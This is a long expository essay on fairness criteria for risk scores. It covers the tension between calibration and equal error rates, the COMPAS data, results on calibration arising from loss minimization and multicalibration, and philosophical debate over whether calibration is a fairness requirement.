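As stated, though, the theorem is slightly too broad. Suppose one cost function is (1 − μ)c_fp + 3μ·c_fn and another is 3(1 − μ)c_fp + μ·c_fn. These are different functions, but both equal 4L for calibrated scores, so two imperfect scores with equal squared losses satisfy both constraints. The theorem holds if "different" means that the constraints require different ratios of squared losses. Equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates do require different ratios when base rates differ, so the main conclusion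 still holds.

### Three experiments

Pleiss and colleagues tried the algorithm on three datasets. They started with scores that were roughly calibrated for both groups, then used held-out data to work out the replacements. For comparison, they equalized both error rates without requiring calibration, using a method by Hardt and colleagues that randomly flips some predictions.

**Income.** The Adult dataset contains 14 demographic and occupational features, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Pleiss et al. required equal generalized false-negative rates for women and men, so that a recruiter using the predictions would not underestimate one sex's earnings more than the other's. They averaged results over a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine. The algorithm equalized the false-negative rates and kept the scores approximately calibrated,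 but the gap in false-positive rates grew and overall error rose, as in the worked example.

In the second dataset, the task was to predict which of 906 adults in four places had a heart condition, and the two groups were middle-aged adults and seniors. The constraint combined both kinds of error, counting a missed condition three times as much as a false alarm. The groups' error costs were nearly equal from the start, so the algorithm changed little and did little harm. This was the only one of the three cases in which Pleiss et al. considered the method viable.

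The heart constraint is also milder than it looks. It weights the total amount of each error across the group, (1 − μ)c_fp and μ·c_fn, and for a calibrated score both equal the group's squared loss, L. The cost is therefore 4L, so the constraint requires only that the two groups have equal squared losses. Weights of 3 and 1 or of 2 and 2 would have had the same effect. The groups' individual error rates can still differ, as the paper points out.

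On the COMPAS recidivism data, no calibrated solution could equalize the generalized false-positive rates for Black and white defendants. Black defendants had the higher rate, and matching it would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving each of them the group's base rate. Two methods that ignore calibration, one of which builds the equal-rate constraint into training, brought the error rates together.

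We can roughly check this with ProPublica's counts. Suppose we score each defendant with the actual rearrest rate for people of the same race and with the same label, either "low" or "medium or high". This score is calibrated and has two values per group. Its generalized false-positive rate is 0.475 for Black defendants and 0.359 for white defendants. The rate for white defendants cannot be raised to 0.475, because no calibrated score can give them a rate above their base rate, which is 0.394 in these counts. Equal generalized false-negative rates are also impossible, because the rate for white defendants is 0.553 and no calibrated score can give Black defendants a rate above 0.486.

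Pleiss et al. conclude that calibration is incompatible with any error-rate constraint in this case. That is a little too strong, because one constraint can always be met. If the cost is c_fp + c_fn, the base-rate score has a cost of μ + (1 − μ) = 1 in every group, and no calibrated score has a higher cost. In the rough check, replacing about 13 percent of white defendants' scores would equalize this sum. But the gap in false-positive rates would fall only from 0.116 to 0.112, so ProPublica's complaint would still apply.

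For such cases, Pleiss et al. recommend improving the predictions for the group with the higher error cost, here Black defendants, by collecting more data or finding better features. In the rough check, the squared loss for that group would have to fall from 0.231 to about 0.191 before equal false-positive rates became possible, which is a large improvement for data this noisy.

### Where the loss comes from

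Both groups' scores are calibrated before the algorithm runs. In the worked example, group 2's score starts with a squared loss of 0.12, and adding the equal-cost constraint raises the loss to 0.16. So the paper shows that equalizing error costs makes scores less accurate if they have to stay calibrated. It doesn't show that calibrating a score makes it less accurate.

Still, there is something to the popular reading. If someone insists on equal false-negative rates and does not care about calibration, there is a much cheaper way to get them. In the group of 2,100 people, one could simply give 0.6 to everyone who had 0.7:

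| Group 2's score | Calibrated? | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Squared loss | Correct at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.7 or 0 | yes | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.120 | 82.9% |
| A random third replaced by 0.4 | yes | 0.267 | 0.400 | 0.160 | 75.2% |
| 0.6 in place of 0.7 | no | 0.171 | 0.400 | 0.126 | 82.9% |

Understating the risk equalizes the false-negative rates while raising squared loss by only 0.006, and it changes no decisions at a threshold of 0.5. It also narrows the gap in false-positive rates. Requiring calibration as well brings the increase in squared loss to 0.04. So calibration can make predictions substantially worse for someone already committed to equal error costs.

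A drawback of this solution is that a score of 0.6 would correspond to a 70 percent risk in group 2 but a 60 percent risk in group 1, where the scores are calibrated. Anyone who knew this would have a reason to read the same score differently depending on the person's group. Pleiss and colleagues give this as a main reason for wanting calibration, since judges would be encouraged to take race into account if scores were calibrated for only one group.

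A conference reviewer of Pleiss et al.'s paper asked for a comparison of this kind, suggesting that they also work out how accurate the best predictor with equal error rates could be without requiring calibration. The reviewer found the impossibility results unsurprising after Kleinberg et al.'s theorem and saw more value in measuring how much performance suffers. That assessment seems fair. The new and important part of the paper is the proof that even one equal-cost constraint unavoidably makes calibrated scores worse.

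Pleiss and colleagues advise practitioners that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both. This advice applies when both are required of the same score. Some later researchers avoid the conflict by requiring that the scores be calibrated and that the decisions made from them have equal error rates.

### The algorithm in later benchmarks

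The algorithm became a standard tool despite its inventors' reservations. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which introduced the software toolkit AIF360, lists it as "calibrated equalized odds" among nine methods for reducing bias. The name overstates what the algorithm does, because equalized odds requires both error rates to match across groups. AIF360 users choose whether to equalize the generalized false-positive rate, the generalized false-negative rate or a weighted combination of the two. The software handles exactly two groups.

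The algorithm has performed poorly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compared 17 methods on eight prediction tasks, with seven types of model and 50 runs of each combination. Three of the 17 methods were versions of this algorithm. The weighted version significantly improved fairness in only 23 percent of scenarios, the lowest of any method. It made both fairness and predictive performance worse in 68 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent across all methods.

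Those numbers count less against the algorithm than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues did not test what it is designed to do. They assessed the fairness of yes-or-no decisions and did not check calibration. One of their four fairness measures was the difference between the groups' overall error rates, and the weighted version tied for the best average rank on it. But the 68 percent figure excludes this measure, because their method for assessing trade-offs could not handle it.

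Equalizing the generalized rates can also make decisions less equal. In the worked example, all 840 people in group 2 who have the outcome originally have a score of 0.7, and those in group 1 could all have 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, they would all get a "yes", so the false-negative rate of the decisions would be zero in both groups. After the algorithm equalizes the generalized false-negative rates, 280 of the 840 people in group 2 have a score of 0.4 and get a "no". The false-negative rate of the decisions is then 33 percent in group 2 and still zero in group 1.

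This may explain why AIF360's version did not seem to improve fairness on the Adult data, as Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) report in *BiMi Sheets*, a set of standard descriptions of such methods. Pleiss and colleagues had equalized generalized false-negative rates on that data. Imperfect calibration is another possible cause, since the algorithm needs calibrated scores as input and does not calibrate them itself.

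## The opposing case: accurate scores become calibrated without being forced

Pleiss and colleagues started with calibrated scores, while Liu and colleagues studied the training that produces the scores. Most practitioners use unconstrained learning, choosing the model with the lowest average loss on past data and imposing no fairness condition. Liu and colleagues argue that calibration by group is often just a "byproduct" of training an accurate model, contrary to the impression left by the COMPAS dispute that developers have to enforce it.

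### The best possible score is calibrated

Let R* = P(Y = 1 | X, A) be the Bayes-optimal score with access to group membership. People in one group with the same R* may have different features, but each combination of features has that same true rate, and so does any mixture of them. In symbols,

P(Y = 1 | R*, A) = E[P(Y = 1 | X, A) | R*, A] = E[R* | R*, A] = R*.

The first step is the tower property of conditional expectation, the rule that the average of subgroup averages, weighted by size, equals the overall average. If the features determine someone's race and sex, the same argument works for race, sex and the two combined, so one score is calibrated for all three groupings.

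A trained model only approximates R*. To measure how far its score R is from calibration and sufficiency, let G = P(Y = 1 | R, A) be the true rate among people with the same score in the same group. Let C = P(Y = 1 | R) be the true rate among everyone with that score. The calibration gap is the average of |R − G|, and the sufficiency gap is the average of |C − G|. The earlier score that understates everyone's risk by ten percentage points has a calibration gap of 0.1 and a sufficiency gap of zero.

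### The square-root bound

The main theorem of Liu and colleagues is that neither gap can exceed

4·√(excess risk / κ),

where the excess risk is the score's expected loss minus that of R*. The constant κ describes how sharply the loss rises as a score moves away from the true probability. It is 1 for squared loss and 2 for logistic loss with natural logarithms. (The paper's value for logistic loss, 2/log 2, fits base-2 logarithms.) For a single group a, the limit is

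2·√(excess risk / (P(A = a)·κ)).

The theorem holds for any score, however someone arrived at it, and even if the predictor cannot see group membership.

The proof is easiest to follow with squared loss, for which the excess risk equals E[(R − R*)²]. Since G is the average of R* among people with the same score and group, this splits into two parts:

E[(R − R*)²] = E[(R − G)²] + E[(G − R*)²].

The first part is the calibration error within groups, and the second is the loss from giving the same score to members of a group who have different risks. Neither can be negative, so the calibration error cannot exceed the excess risk. An average distance is never larger than the square root of the average squared distance, so the calibration gap is at most √(excess risk), without the factor of 4.

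The 4 comes from the proof for the sufficiency gap. R* has no sufficiency gap, so Liu and colleagues bound how much the true rates can change when R replaces R*. They use the inequality (x + y)² ≤ 2x² + 2y² twice, and each use multiplies the bound on the squared gap by four. A shorter argument avoids the 4. Among people with a given score, C is the average of G, so no other single number has a smaller mean squared distance from G. C is therefore at least as close to G as R is, and the sufficiency gap is also at most √(excess risk). For a group that makes up a share p of the population, the excess risk has to be divided by p, because in the worst case all of it falls on that group. This argument also shows that the paper's theorem is right to have a 2 in its single-group bound on sufficiency, although the printed derivation ends with a 4.

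With squared loss and an excess risk of 0.0025, the largest possible gaps are:

| | Theorem as stated | Shorter argument |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| A group that is 10% of the population | 0.32 | 0.16 |

A limit of 0.20 would allow scores to be wrong by 20 percentage points on average, which is too inaccurate for a lender or a judge. The limits in the second column cannot be made tighter. If everyone scores 0.5 and two equally large groups have rates of 0.45 and 0.55, with no other information available, the excess risk is 0.0025 and both gaps are 0.05. Even these tighter limits allow a serious error in a small group. If scores are perfect for 90 percent of people and wrong by 0.16 for the rest, the excess risk is again about 0.0025.

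We normally can't calculate the bound for a real model either, because the loss of R* is unknown. Checking whether a particular score is calibrated requires comparing it with outcomes in each group. The theorem is more useful for explaining why scores are so often calibrated.

### Three sources of excess risk

For squared loss, Liu and colleagues divide the excess risk into three parts. The first is estimation error, the difference between the trained model and the best model of its type, which shrinks as the training data grow. The second is the difference between the best model of that type and P(Y = 1 | X), the best possible score that doesn't use group membership. A more flexible type of model reduces this difference.

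The third part is the information about the outcome in group membership that the other features lack. It equals the average variance of R* among people with the same features, and neither more data nor a more flexible model can reduce it. Suppose that among people with certain features, the rate of the outcome is 0.3 in group a and 0.5 in group b. If half of these people belong to each group, the best score that doesn't use group membership is 0.4. That score is off by 0.1 for everyone, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the excess risk.

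This part disappears when the features reveal the group, and it is small when they nearly do. If 95 percent of the people with those features belong to group a, the best score is 0.31 and the contribution to excess risk falls to 0.0019. The score is then wrong by 0.01 for members of group a but by 0.19 for the few members of group b. The average gap can therefore be low even when errors are large for people whose features are typical of another group.

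In the appendix, Liu and colleagues also bound the sufficiency gap of the best score that doesn't use group membership by √(2·ln 2·I), where I is the number of bits that group membership adds about the outcome once the features are known. In the half-and-half example, I is about 0.03, so the bound is 0.2, twice the actual gap. Another bound, for continuous attributes such as age, grows with the average error in predicting the attribute from the features.

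### Why the square root stays

Liu and colleagues use an example to show that the gaps do not always shrink in proportion to the excess risk. A proportional bound would be stronger than a square-root bound, because the square root of a small number is much larger than the number itself. In the example, each person is a random point on a circle, and the chance of the outcome varies smoothly from 0.25 on one side to 0.75 on the other. The learner knows all this except the direction in which the risk rises, which it has to estimate from n people. A random line through the centre divides the population into groups.

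The estimated direction is typically off by an angle of order 1/√n. The excess risk depends on the square of that angle, so it falls like 1/n, but the gaps depend on the angle itself and fall more slowly, like 1/√n. For instance, an error of 0.1 radians (about six degrees) produces an excess risk of 0.0003. If the dividing line runs along the estimated direction, the sufficiency gap is 0.016, about nine-tenths of the square root of the excess risk.

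The lower bound applies to every method of learning a linear score from the data, including methods designed to produce calibration. In such a case, adding a calibration constraint therefore could not improve much on ordinary training. A second version of the example shows that the gap for a group with share p can be on the order of 1/√(pn), so small groups need more data.

### More accuracy does not bring equal error rates

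Separation behaves quite differently. Liu and colleagues define the separation gap by comparing people with the same outcome: it is the average difference between a group's average score and the average score in the whole population. For R*, they prove that this gap is at least

(loss of R* / loss of the overall base rate) × Q,

where both losses are squared losses, and Q is the average distance between a person's group base rate and the overall base rate. The fraction is the share of the variation in outcomes that even R* cannot predict. The bound is zero if prediction can be perfect or if base rates are equal, the two exceptions in the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. In all other cases it puts a number on the conflict.

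ProPublica's uncorrected counts give a Q of about 0.058. If the best possible squared loss for these defendants were 0.20, compared with 0.249 from predicting the overall base rate for everyone, R* would have a separation gap of at least 0.047. For any other score, the guaranteed minimum is lower by 2·√(excess risk/κ). An excess risk of 0.0025 lowers it by 0.1, which leaves no guarantee. With these figures, the bound is above zero only if the excess risk is below about 0.0005.

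Liu and colleagues summarize this by saying that a score violates separation more strongly as its excess risk falls. They prove something slightly weaker, that the guaranteed minimum for the separation gap rises. The gap itself could shrink as long as it stays above that minimum. They prove a similar bound for independence, where the minimum for R* is Q regardless of how predictable the outcomes are.

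### Experiments on income and rearrest

Liu and colleagues tested the theory with logistic regression on two datasets, using 80 percent of each for training and 20 percent for testing. The larger dataset, Adult income, covered 48,842 people. The researchers sorted the test scores into ten equal intervals and compared how often men and women, and people of different races, earned more than $50,000.

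Training did not require the model to be calibrated for any of the groups tested, but its scores were close to calibrated for both sex and race when it could use those attributes. Without the group attribute, calibration was only slightly worse, and the groups' 95 percent confidence intervals still overlapped in every score range. Results were similar for groups defined by age, education, type of employer and working hours, and for combinations of race and sex, with overlap in most or all score ranges.

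Overlapping confidence intervals are fairly weak evidence, because a small group's intervals are wide enough to overlap with almost anything. The tests that varied the model's quality are more convincing. As the number of training examples grew, both the logistic loss and the sufficiency gap fell, and the sufficiency gap for race approached zero. The separation gap did not shrink. Removing features or restricting the model's weights raised both the loss and the sufficiency gap. These tests track the loss rather than the excess risk, which nobody can observe, but the pattern matches the theory's predictions.

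The second dataset had seven features for 7,214 defendants from the Broward County data. Scores were again largely calibrated by sex, race and age, except in intervals with very few people. With more training data, the sufficiency gap for race fell, while the separation gap settled at about 0.05, close to the rough figure of 0.047 above. The sufficiency gap for sex stayed at about 0.03.

That last number may be mostly noise. The test set has about 1,440 people, and the measurement splits them into eight groups by score. If a fifth of them are women, each group contains about 36 women, and chance alone would produce a measured gap of about 0.02 even for a perfectly sufficient score.

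### When calibration is an adequate standard

Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an appropriate standard of fairness "only when we expect unconstrained machine learning to be fair", and they do not present their result as a defence of unconstrained learning. Ordinary training produces calibrated scores if the type of model is rich enough, the data are plentiful and the features roughly reveal the group. The scores become calibrated by approaching R*, which may itself be objectionable, for instance because its error rates differ between groups.

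This weakens Northpointe's defence. If nearly any competent model passes the calibration test, passing is little evidence that a developer took care to treat groups fairly. Failing is more informative, because a large calibration gap means the score is less accurate than it could be with the same data and knowledge of the group.

### Calibration without near-perfect scores

The bound is useful only for scores close to R*, and real models may be far from it. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) consider it unrealistic to assume that the models used in practice include one that predicts the true probabilities. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, they prove a result that does not need this assumption and covers many groups at once.

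Multicalibration is approximate calibration on a large collection of overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), with an algorithm that repeatedly finds a group with wrong scores and corrects them. Błasiok and colleagues ask whether minimizing a loss, without this correction procedure, could also produce multicalibration. They define the groups through auditors, which are small neural networks with k nodes that take a person's features and score and return a number between −1 and 1. An auditor might return 1 for women over 60 with scores near 0.7, and 0 for everyone else. A score is multicalibrated to within γ if, for every such auditor, the product of the auditor's output and Y − R has an average between −γ and γ.

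The proof uses the fact that if that average is β for some auditor, adding β times the auditor's output to the score lowers the squared loss by at least β². A neural network can incorporate the auditor and make this correction with k + 2 extra nodes. So whenever a network with n nodes is badly miscalibrated for some group, a slightly larger network has a noticeably lower loss.

That does not show that the best network with n nodes is multicalibrated, since it has no room for the extra nodes. But the lowest achievable loss starts at 1 or less, never rises as networks grow and cannot go below zero, so adding k + 2 nodes can lower it by more than a given amount α for at most (k + 2)/α values of n. At every other size, any network whose loss is within ε of the best for that size is multicalibrated to within √(α + ε).

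Suppose the auditors have 100 nodes, γ is 0.05 and ε is close to zero. Then there are at most 40,800 unlucky sizes, about 4 percent of the sizes up to a million nodes. If γ is 0.01, the limit is just over a million, so the theorem gives no guarantee for networks of up to a million nodes. Błasiok and colleagues could not show that neural networks have this many unlucky sizes, but a simpler family of models does when a weaker condition replaces multicalibration. Adding a small penalty for each node during training avoids the unlucky sizes altogether.

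A γ of 0.05 is also a weaker guarantee than it looks, because the definition averages errors over the whole population. The scores for a group that makes up a tenth of the population could still be wrong by 0.5 on average. The same proof gives a tighter limit if we account for group size. Correcting an average error of e in a group with share p lowers the squared loss by at least p·e², so e can be at most 0.16 in this example, the same figure as for a 10 percent group in the earlier table.

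The theorem assumes unlimited data and computing power, and it applies only to networks that have almost the lowest loss possible for their size. Real training methods may not find such networks. A small network must also be able to identify the groups from the features, so the theorem does not cover groups that the features do not reveal. Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading their result as "fairness comes for free". In 2023 they knew of no experiments that had measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets.

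### Which models can correct themselves

For some types of model, minimizing the loss does not even produce overall calibration. Logistic regression is one of them, according to Błasiok and colleagues. The experiments on income and rearrest are consistent with this, because they show only that logistic regression came close to calibration on two datasets.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, help explain the difference. They analyse a procedure that trains a model to minimize squared loss, adds its score as a feature for the next model, and repeats this until the loss stops falling. The result depends on which corrections the models can make. If they can raise or lower the scores of a whole group, the final score is right on average in each group, a condition called multiaccuracy. If they can also correct only the group members whose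 current score is in a given interval, the final score is multicalibrated after one rounding step.

A logistic regression that includes group membership can shift a whole group's scores up or down, but it usually cannot change only the group's scores near 0.7. It may therefore give a group the right average while overstating its high risks and understating its low ones. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon also point out that the theorem about neural networks is not constructive, and see their procedure as a practical alternative. Their procedure does not necessarily need less data than older methods, since more expressive models are harder to learn.

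Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) found in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* that ordinary training often leaves multicalibration error that further training can reduce. They trained standard models on six tasks, using linear models for tabular data and neural networks for images and text. They then applied one more round of squared-loss minimization, using small decision trees that took the original score and group membership as inputs. The original model had clearly higher multicalibration error than the corrected ones in every task except predicting travel time.

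Their results also show what happened to accuracy. The calibration error here is a smoothed measure for the group with the worst result:

| Task | Squared loss before | Squared loss after | Worst-group calibration error before | Worst-group calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion type | 0.226 | 0.148 | 0.291 | 0.089 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.183 | 0.143 | 0.282 | 0.087 |
| Toxic comments | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.119 | 0.025 |
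| Age from a photograph | 0.0051 | 0.0011 | 0.111 | 0.021 |
| Amount of income | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.155 | 0.044 |
| Travel time | 0.0302 | 0.0298 | 0.072 | 0.032 |

Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that loss minimization alone is often not enough. That is true of their original models, but those models were also far from the lowest loss available. Correcting them improved accuracy in every task, with the smallest gain in travel time, where the original model was already well calibrated. The skin lesion model probably also lacked group information, since it worked from images while the correction could use the patient's age and sex. The experiments are therefore evidence against assuming that any trained model will be calibrated, but they are consistent with the claim that accuracy and calibration improve together.

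The tree method guarantees a multicalibration error of at most √ε, apart from rounding, if running it a second time would lower the squared loss by no more than ε. Jin and colleagues could not prove that ε is always small, and they give an artificial counterexample in which the original score contains no information. In their six tasks, a second run never lowered the test loss by more than about 0.0001, which would correspond to an error of at most about 0.01.

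A separate correction step also usually takes data away from training the original model. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon cite experiments by Hansen and colleagues in which, on some benchmark tasks, methods designed only for overall calibration produced better multicalibration than holding back part of the data to correct each group.

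## Whether calibration is a requirement of fairness at all

Requiring calibration reduces accuracy mainly when equal error costs across groups are also required, and Pleiss and colleagues advise choosing between calibration and equal error costs. The right choice depends on whether calibration matters morally. Philosophers disagree about that, partly because several of them use "calibration" to mean sufficiency.

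### The argument from evidence

Pleiss and colleagues want calibration largely because a judge who knows that equal scores carry different risks in different groups has a reason to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. But a judge who ignores the difference treats the safer people as if they were as risky as the others. Either way, someone seems to have a complaint that would not arise if each score meant the same risk in every group.

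Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a score should be equally good evidence whichever group a person belongs to, and that using a score that isn't seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

This argument supports only sufficiency, because it relies on a comparison between people who have the same score, whatever that score is. Hedden accepts in a footnote that fairness may require only sufficiency, and describes calibration by group as that fairness condition plus an accuracy requirement.

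Sufficiency alone permits some absurd scores. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), which also defines "calibration" as sufficiency, gives the example of a score equal to one minus the true risk. Someone with a 5 percent risk of default would score 0.95. Calibration by group rules this out. The obvious reason to want it is that people will read 0.95 as a 95 percent risk, but that reason would be just as good if there were only one group.

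### Hedden's coins and rooms

Hedden also argues by elimination. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, then fairness does not require that criterion. So he describes a predictor that he thinks nobody could call unfair and checks which criteria it violates.

Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into room A or room B. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly their labelled rates, half the people in each room get heads.

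| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria from the literature, and this predictor violates ten of them even though the base rates are equal. The exception is calibration by group, which a predictor that reads accurate labels always satisfies in expectation.

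Hedden recognizes that calibration isn't shown to be necessary for fairness just because one example fails to rule it out, and a small change to the example is evidence against it. Suppose the predictor halves every label, so that a coin labelled 0.6 gets a score of 0.3. The scores are now miscalibrated in both rooms, but people with identical coins still get identical scores, whichever room they are in. If the original predictor was fair to both rooms, this one seems to be fair too. It still satisfies sufficiency, so Hedden's method appears to rule out calibration by group as a requirement of fairness without ruling out sufficiency.

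According to a summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, *People Are Not Coins* argues that Hedden's argument does not apply to most current automated decision systems, and that some of the criteria he rejects might be necessary for some of them. Hedden had already granted that rooms differ from races, since rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect how the coins land. One counterexample is still enough to refute a claim about all predictors. But a criterion that is unnecessary in general may be necessary for courts or banks, so the coin example cannot settle the COMPAS dispute.

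Benjamin Eva, another philosopher, tries to do to calibration what Hedden did to the other criteria. In his example, an algorithm scores drivers' accident risk by their credit rating alone, and the four groups are equally large:

| Driver | True risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

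A score of 5 percent corresponds to a higher risk among the young, and a score of 10 percent to a higher risk among the old. The algorithm violates both calibration and sufficiency, but the two discrepancies offset each other, and Eva considers it fair to both age groups. He prefers base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to match the difference between their base rates. Both differences are zero here, so the algorithm satisfies this condition. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) show in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration.

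The algorithm is not obviously fair, though. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that credit ratings predict nothing about young drivers, yet the algorithm doubles the score of those with bad credit. An old driver with good credit gets a score that is too high relative to a young driver's, and is not helped when old drivers with bad credit get scores that are too low.

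### People belong to many groups

Hu also rejects the argument from evidence, because a score can be calibrated for some of the groups a person belongs to but not for others. In her main example, people in eight equally large groups all have a risk score of 8 out of 10, and the outcome occurs at these rates:

| | Men aged 35 | Women aged 35 | Men aged 20 | Women aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
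| White | 100% | 60% | 90% | 70% |

The average risk is 80 percent for Black people, for white people and for each age, but 92.5 percent for men and 67.5 percent for women. Emily is white, female and 20 years old. Her risk is 80 percent if we group her by race, 67.5 percent if we group her by sex, and 70 percent if we use all three facts. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. We can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right way to group her, and Hu sees no argument that it is. Calibration for every possible group would require perfect prediction, because otherwise we could define a group of the people the predictor got wrong. Hu's objection applies equally to sufficiency.

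COMPAS scores correspond to about the same risk for Black and white defendants, but according to Corbett-Davies and Goel, women with a score of seven reoffend about as often as men with a score of five. Some judges mentally discount women's scores for this reason.

Hu is right that calibration by race does not make two people's scores equivalent. But if sufficiency holds, someone who knows only a person's score and race has no reason to treat the races differently. Jessica Hullman makes a similar point about decisions in general in a 2024 blog post. Acting as if calibrated scores were the true probabilities is the best policy for someone who knows nothing else about the case, but doctors and other experts often know more. So the argument from evidence gives us a reason to want sufficiency for the groups that a score's users can see, but that reason is weaker the more those users know about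 each person.

### Who is worse off

In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) look at the effects of scores instead of their meaning. They treat unfairness as wrongful discrimination. Leaving aside cases of prejudice, this means treating people worse because of their social group in a way that leaves the group worse off relative to others. They too define calibration as sufficiency, and argue that violating it is unfair only in some cases.

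Their unfair case is a film service that tells Ann and Bob how likely they are to enjoy each film. Enjoying a film is worth 1, disliking it is worth −1 and skipping it is worth 0, so both should watch whenever the chance of enjoyment is above 0.5. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men, and Bob does not know this. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Ann gains 0.25 per film on average. If Bob's scores are all 0.2 too high, he watches every film with a true chance above 0.3, and his average gain falls to 0.21. The service leaves men worse off because they are men, so it discriminates against them.

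The unfairness comes from the difference between Ann and Bob. If Ann's scores were also 0.2 too high, both would gain 0.21, and the service would be worse for everyone but would not discriminate. Sufficiency would then hold even though calibration failed. The example therefore supports sufficiency as a standard of fairness, and calibration only as a way of making scores useful.

It also shows that neither condition is enough. Suppose the service gave men their base-rate score, 0.5, for every film and kept giving women accurate scores. Both sexes' scores would be calibrated, but Bob's average gain would fall to zero. By Loi and Heitz's standard, he would be worse off with these calibrated scores than with the miscalibrated ones.

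In Loi and Heitz's other case, a judge refuses parole to everyone labeled "high-risk". The labels come from different thresholds for men and women, chosen to equalize both error rates between the sexes. Because the base rates differ, the labels violate predictive parity. Loi and Heitz count only one harm, keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. This happens to the same share of harmless men as of harmless women, so they conclude that neither sex is worse off and the violation is not discriminatory.

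That conclusion depends on which people we average over. Suppose the base rates are 0.4 for men and 0.2 for women, and the judge wrongly refuses parole to 20 percent of the harmless people in each group. That is 12 percent of all men but 16 percent of all women. The argument can be repaired, because the judge could choose other thresholds that equalize these percentages, and the labels would generally still violate predictive parity.

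The more serious limitation is that the argument concerns labels, and the scores behind them may be perfectly calibrated. Loi and Heitz rightly reply that the label, not the score, affects the prisoner. But Hedden also denies that fairness requires equal positive predictive values, so he could accept the whole example.

### The argument from ordinary hiring

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, gives a more direct argument against calibration. Loi and Heitz take their definition of discrimination from him, and he too is concerned with sufficiency. His argument has three steps:

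1. In hiring, a lack of calibration is not unfair bias.
2. Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
3. Therefore a lack of calibration is not unfair bias in sentencing either.

The first step rests on an example in which past discrimination has kept women from getting the experience a job requires. As a result, 180 of 500 male applicants are qualified, compared with 20 of 500 female applicants. A hiring committee correctly judges 90 percent of qualified applicants and 90 percent of unqualified applicants, among both men and women.

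| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Judged qualified | 194 | 66 |
| Judged qualified and actually qualified | 162 (84%) | 18 (27%) |

Researchers often test for bias in hiring by sending out identical applications under male and female names. This test would find no bias here, even though a favourable verdict is much better evidence of ability for a man than for a woman. Lippert-Rasmussen adds that if this difference were unfair to men, they could complain even about a process that favoured them. If bonus points for men raised the pass rate to 95 percent for qualified men and 20 percent for unqualified men, about 73 percent of the men who passed would be qualified, compared with 27 percent of the women. By the calibration standard, the process would still be biased against men.

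For the second step, he considers and rejects several possible differences between hiring and sentencing. For instance, he argues that the courts' use of an algorithm can hardly matter, because a committee and a computer that reached the same verdict on every applicant would be equally fair. He admits that this does not prove the two cases are alike, and places the burden of proof on those who think they differ.

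Like the judge's labels, the committee's verdicts are yes-or-no decisions, so Hedden could accept this example too. However, the example extends easily to scores. Among men and women combined, 69 percent of the applicants the committee judged qualified are qualified. If the committee gave each of these applicants a score of 0.69, identical applications would still get identical scores, but sufficiency would fail.

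The extended example works because an applicant's sex carries information that the application lacks. Hedden describes the same situation with unlabeled coins. If every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 0.3 chance, a predictor that ignores rooms has to give every coin the same score, which violates sufficiency. Hedden would rather let the predictor use the rooms. Lippert-Rasmussen objects that calibrating the hiring process would require treating applicants differently because of their sex, which Hedden's argument from evidence was supposed to prevent. In such cases, calibration and blindness to group membership are competing ideas of equal treatment, and neither example shows which is right.

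Real lenders face the same conflict. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, found that adding race and gender to the risk model would correct its miscalibration. Adding them would also lower approval rates for Black borrowers by 3 percentage points, raise their average annual borrowing cost by 0.8 percentage points, and raise approval rates for women by 1.5 percentage points. Making scores equally good evidence for every group is not enough to show that all of these changes are fairer.

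Lippert-Rasmussen also argues against calibration by adapting an argument from the philosopher Robert Long. Long argues that a higher false-positive rate for Black defendants gives them no procedural complaint, because a white defendant with the same record would have received the same COMPAS score. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that an unqualified man in the hiring example would likewise have had the same chance of passing if he had been a woman. If Long's argument discredits equal error rates, the same reasoning should discredit calibration. The parallel holds only when the predictor ignores group membership. Bob, for example, would have received better film scores as a woman, so he does have a complaint.

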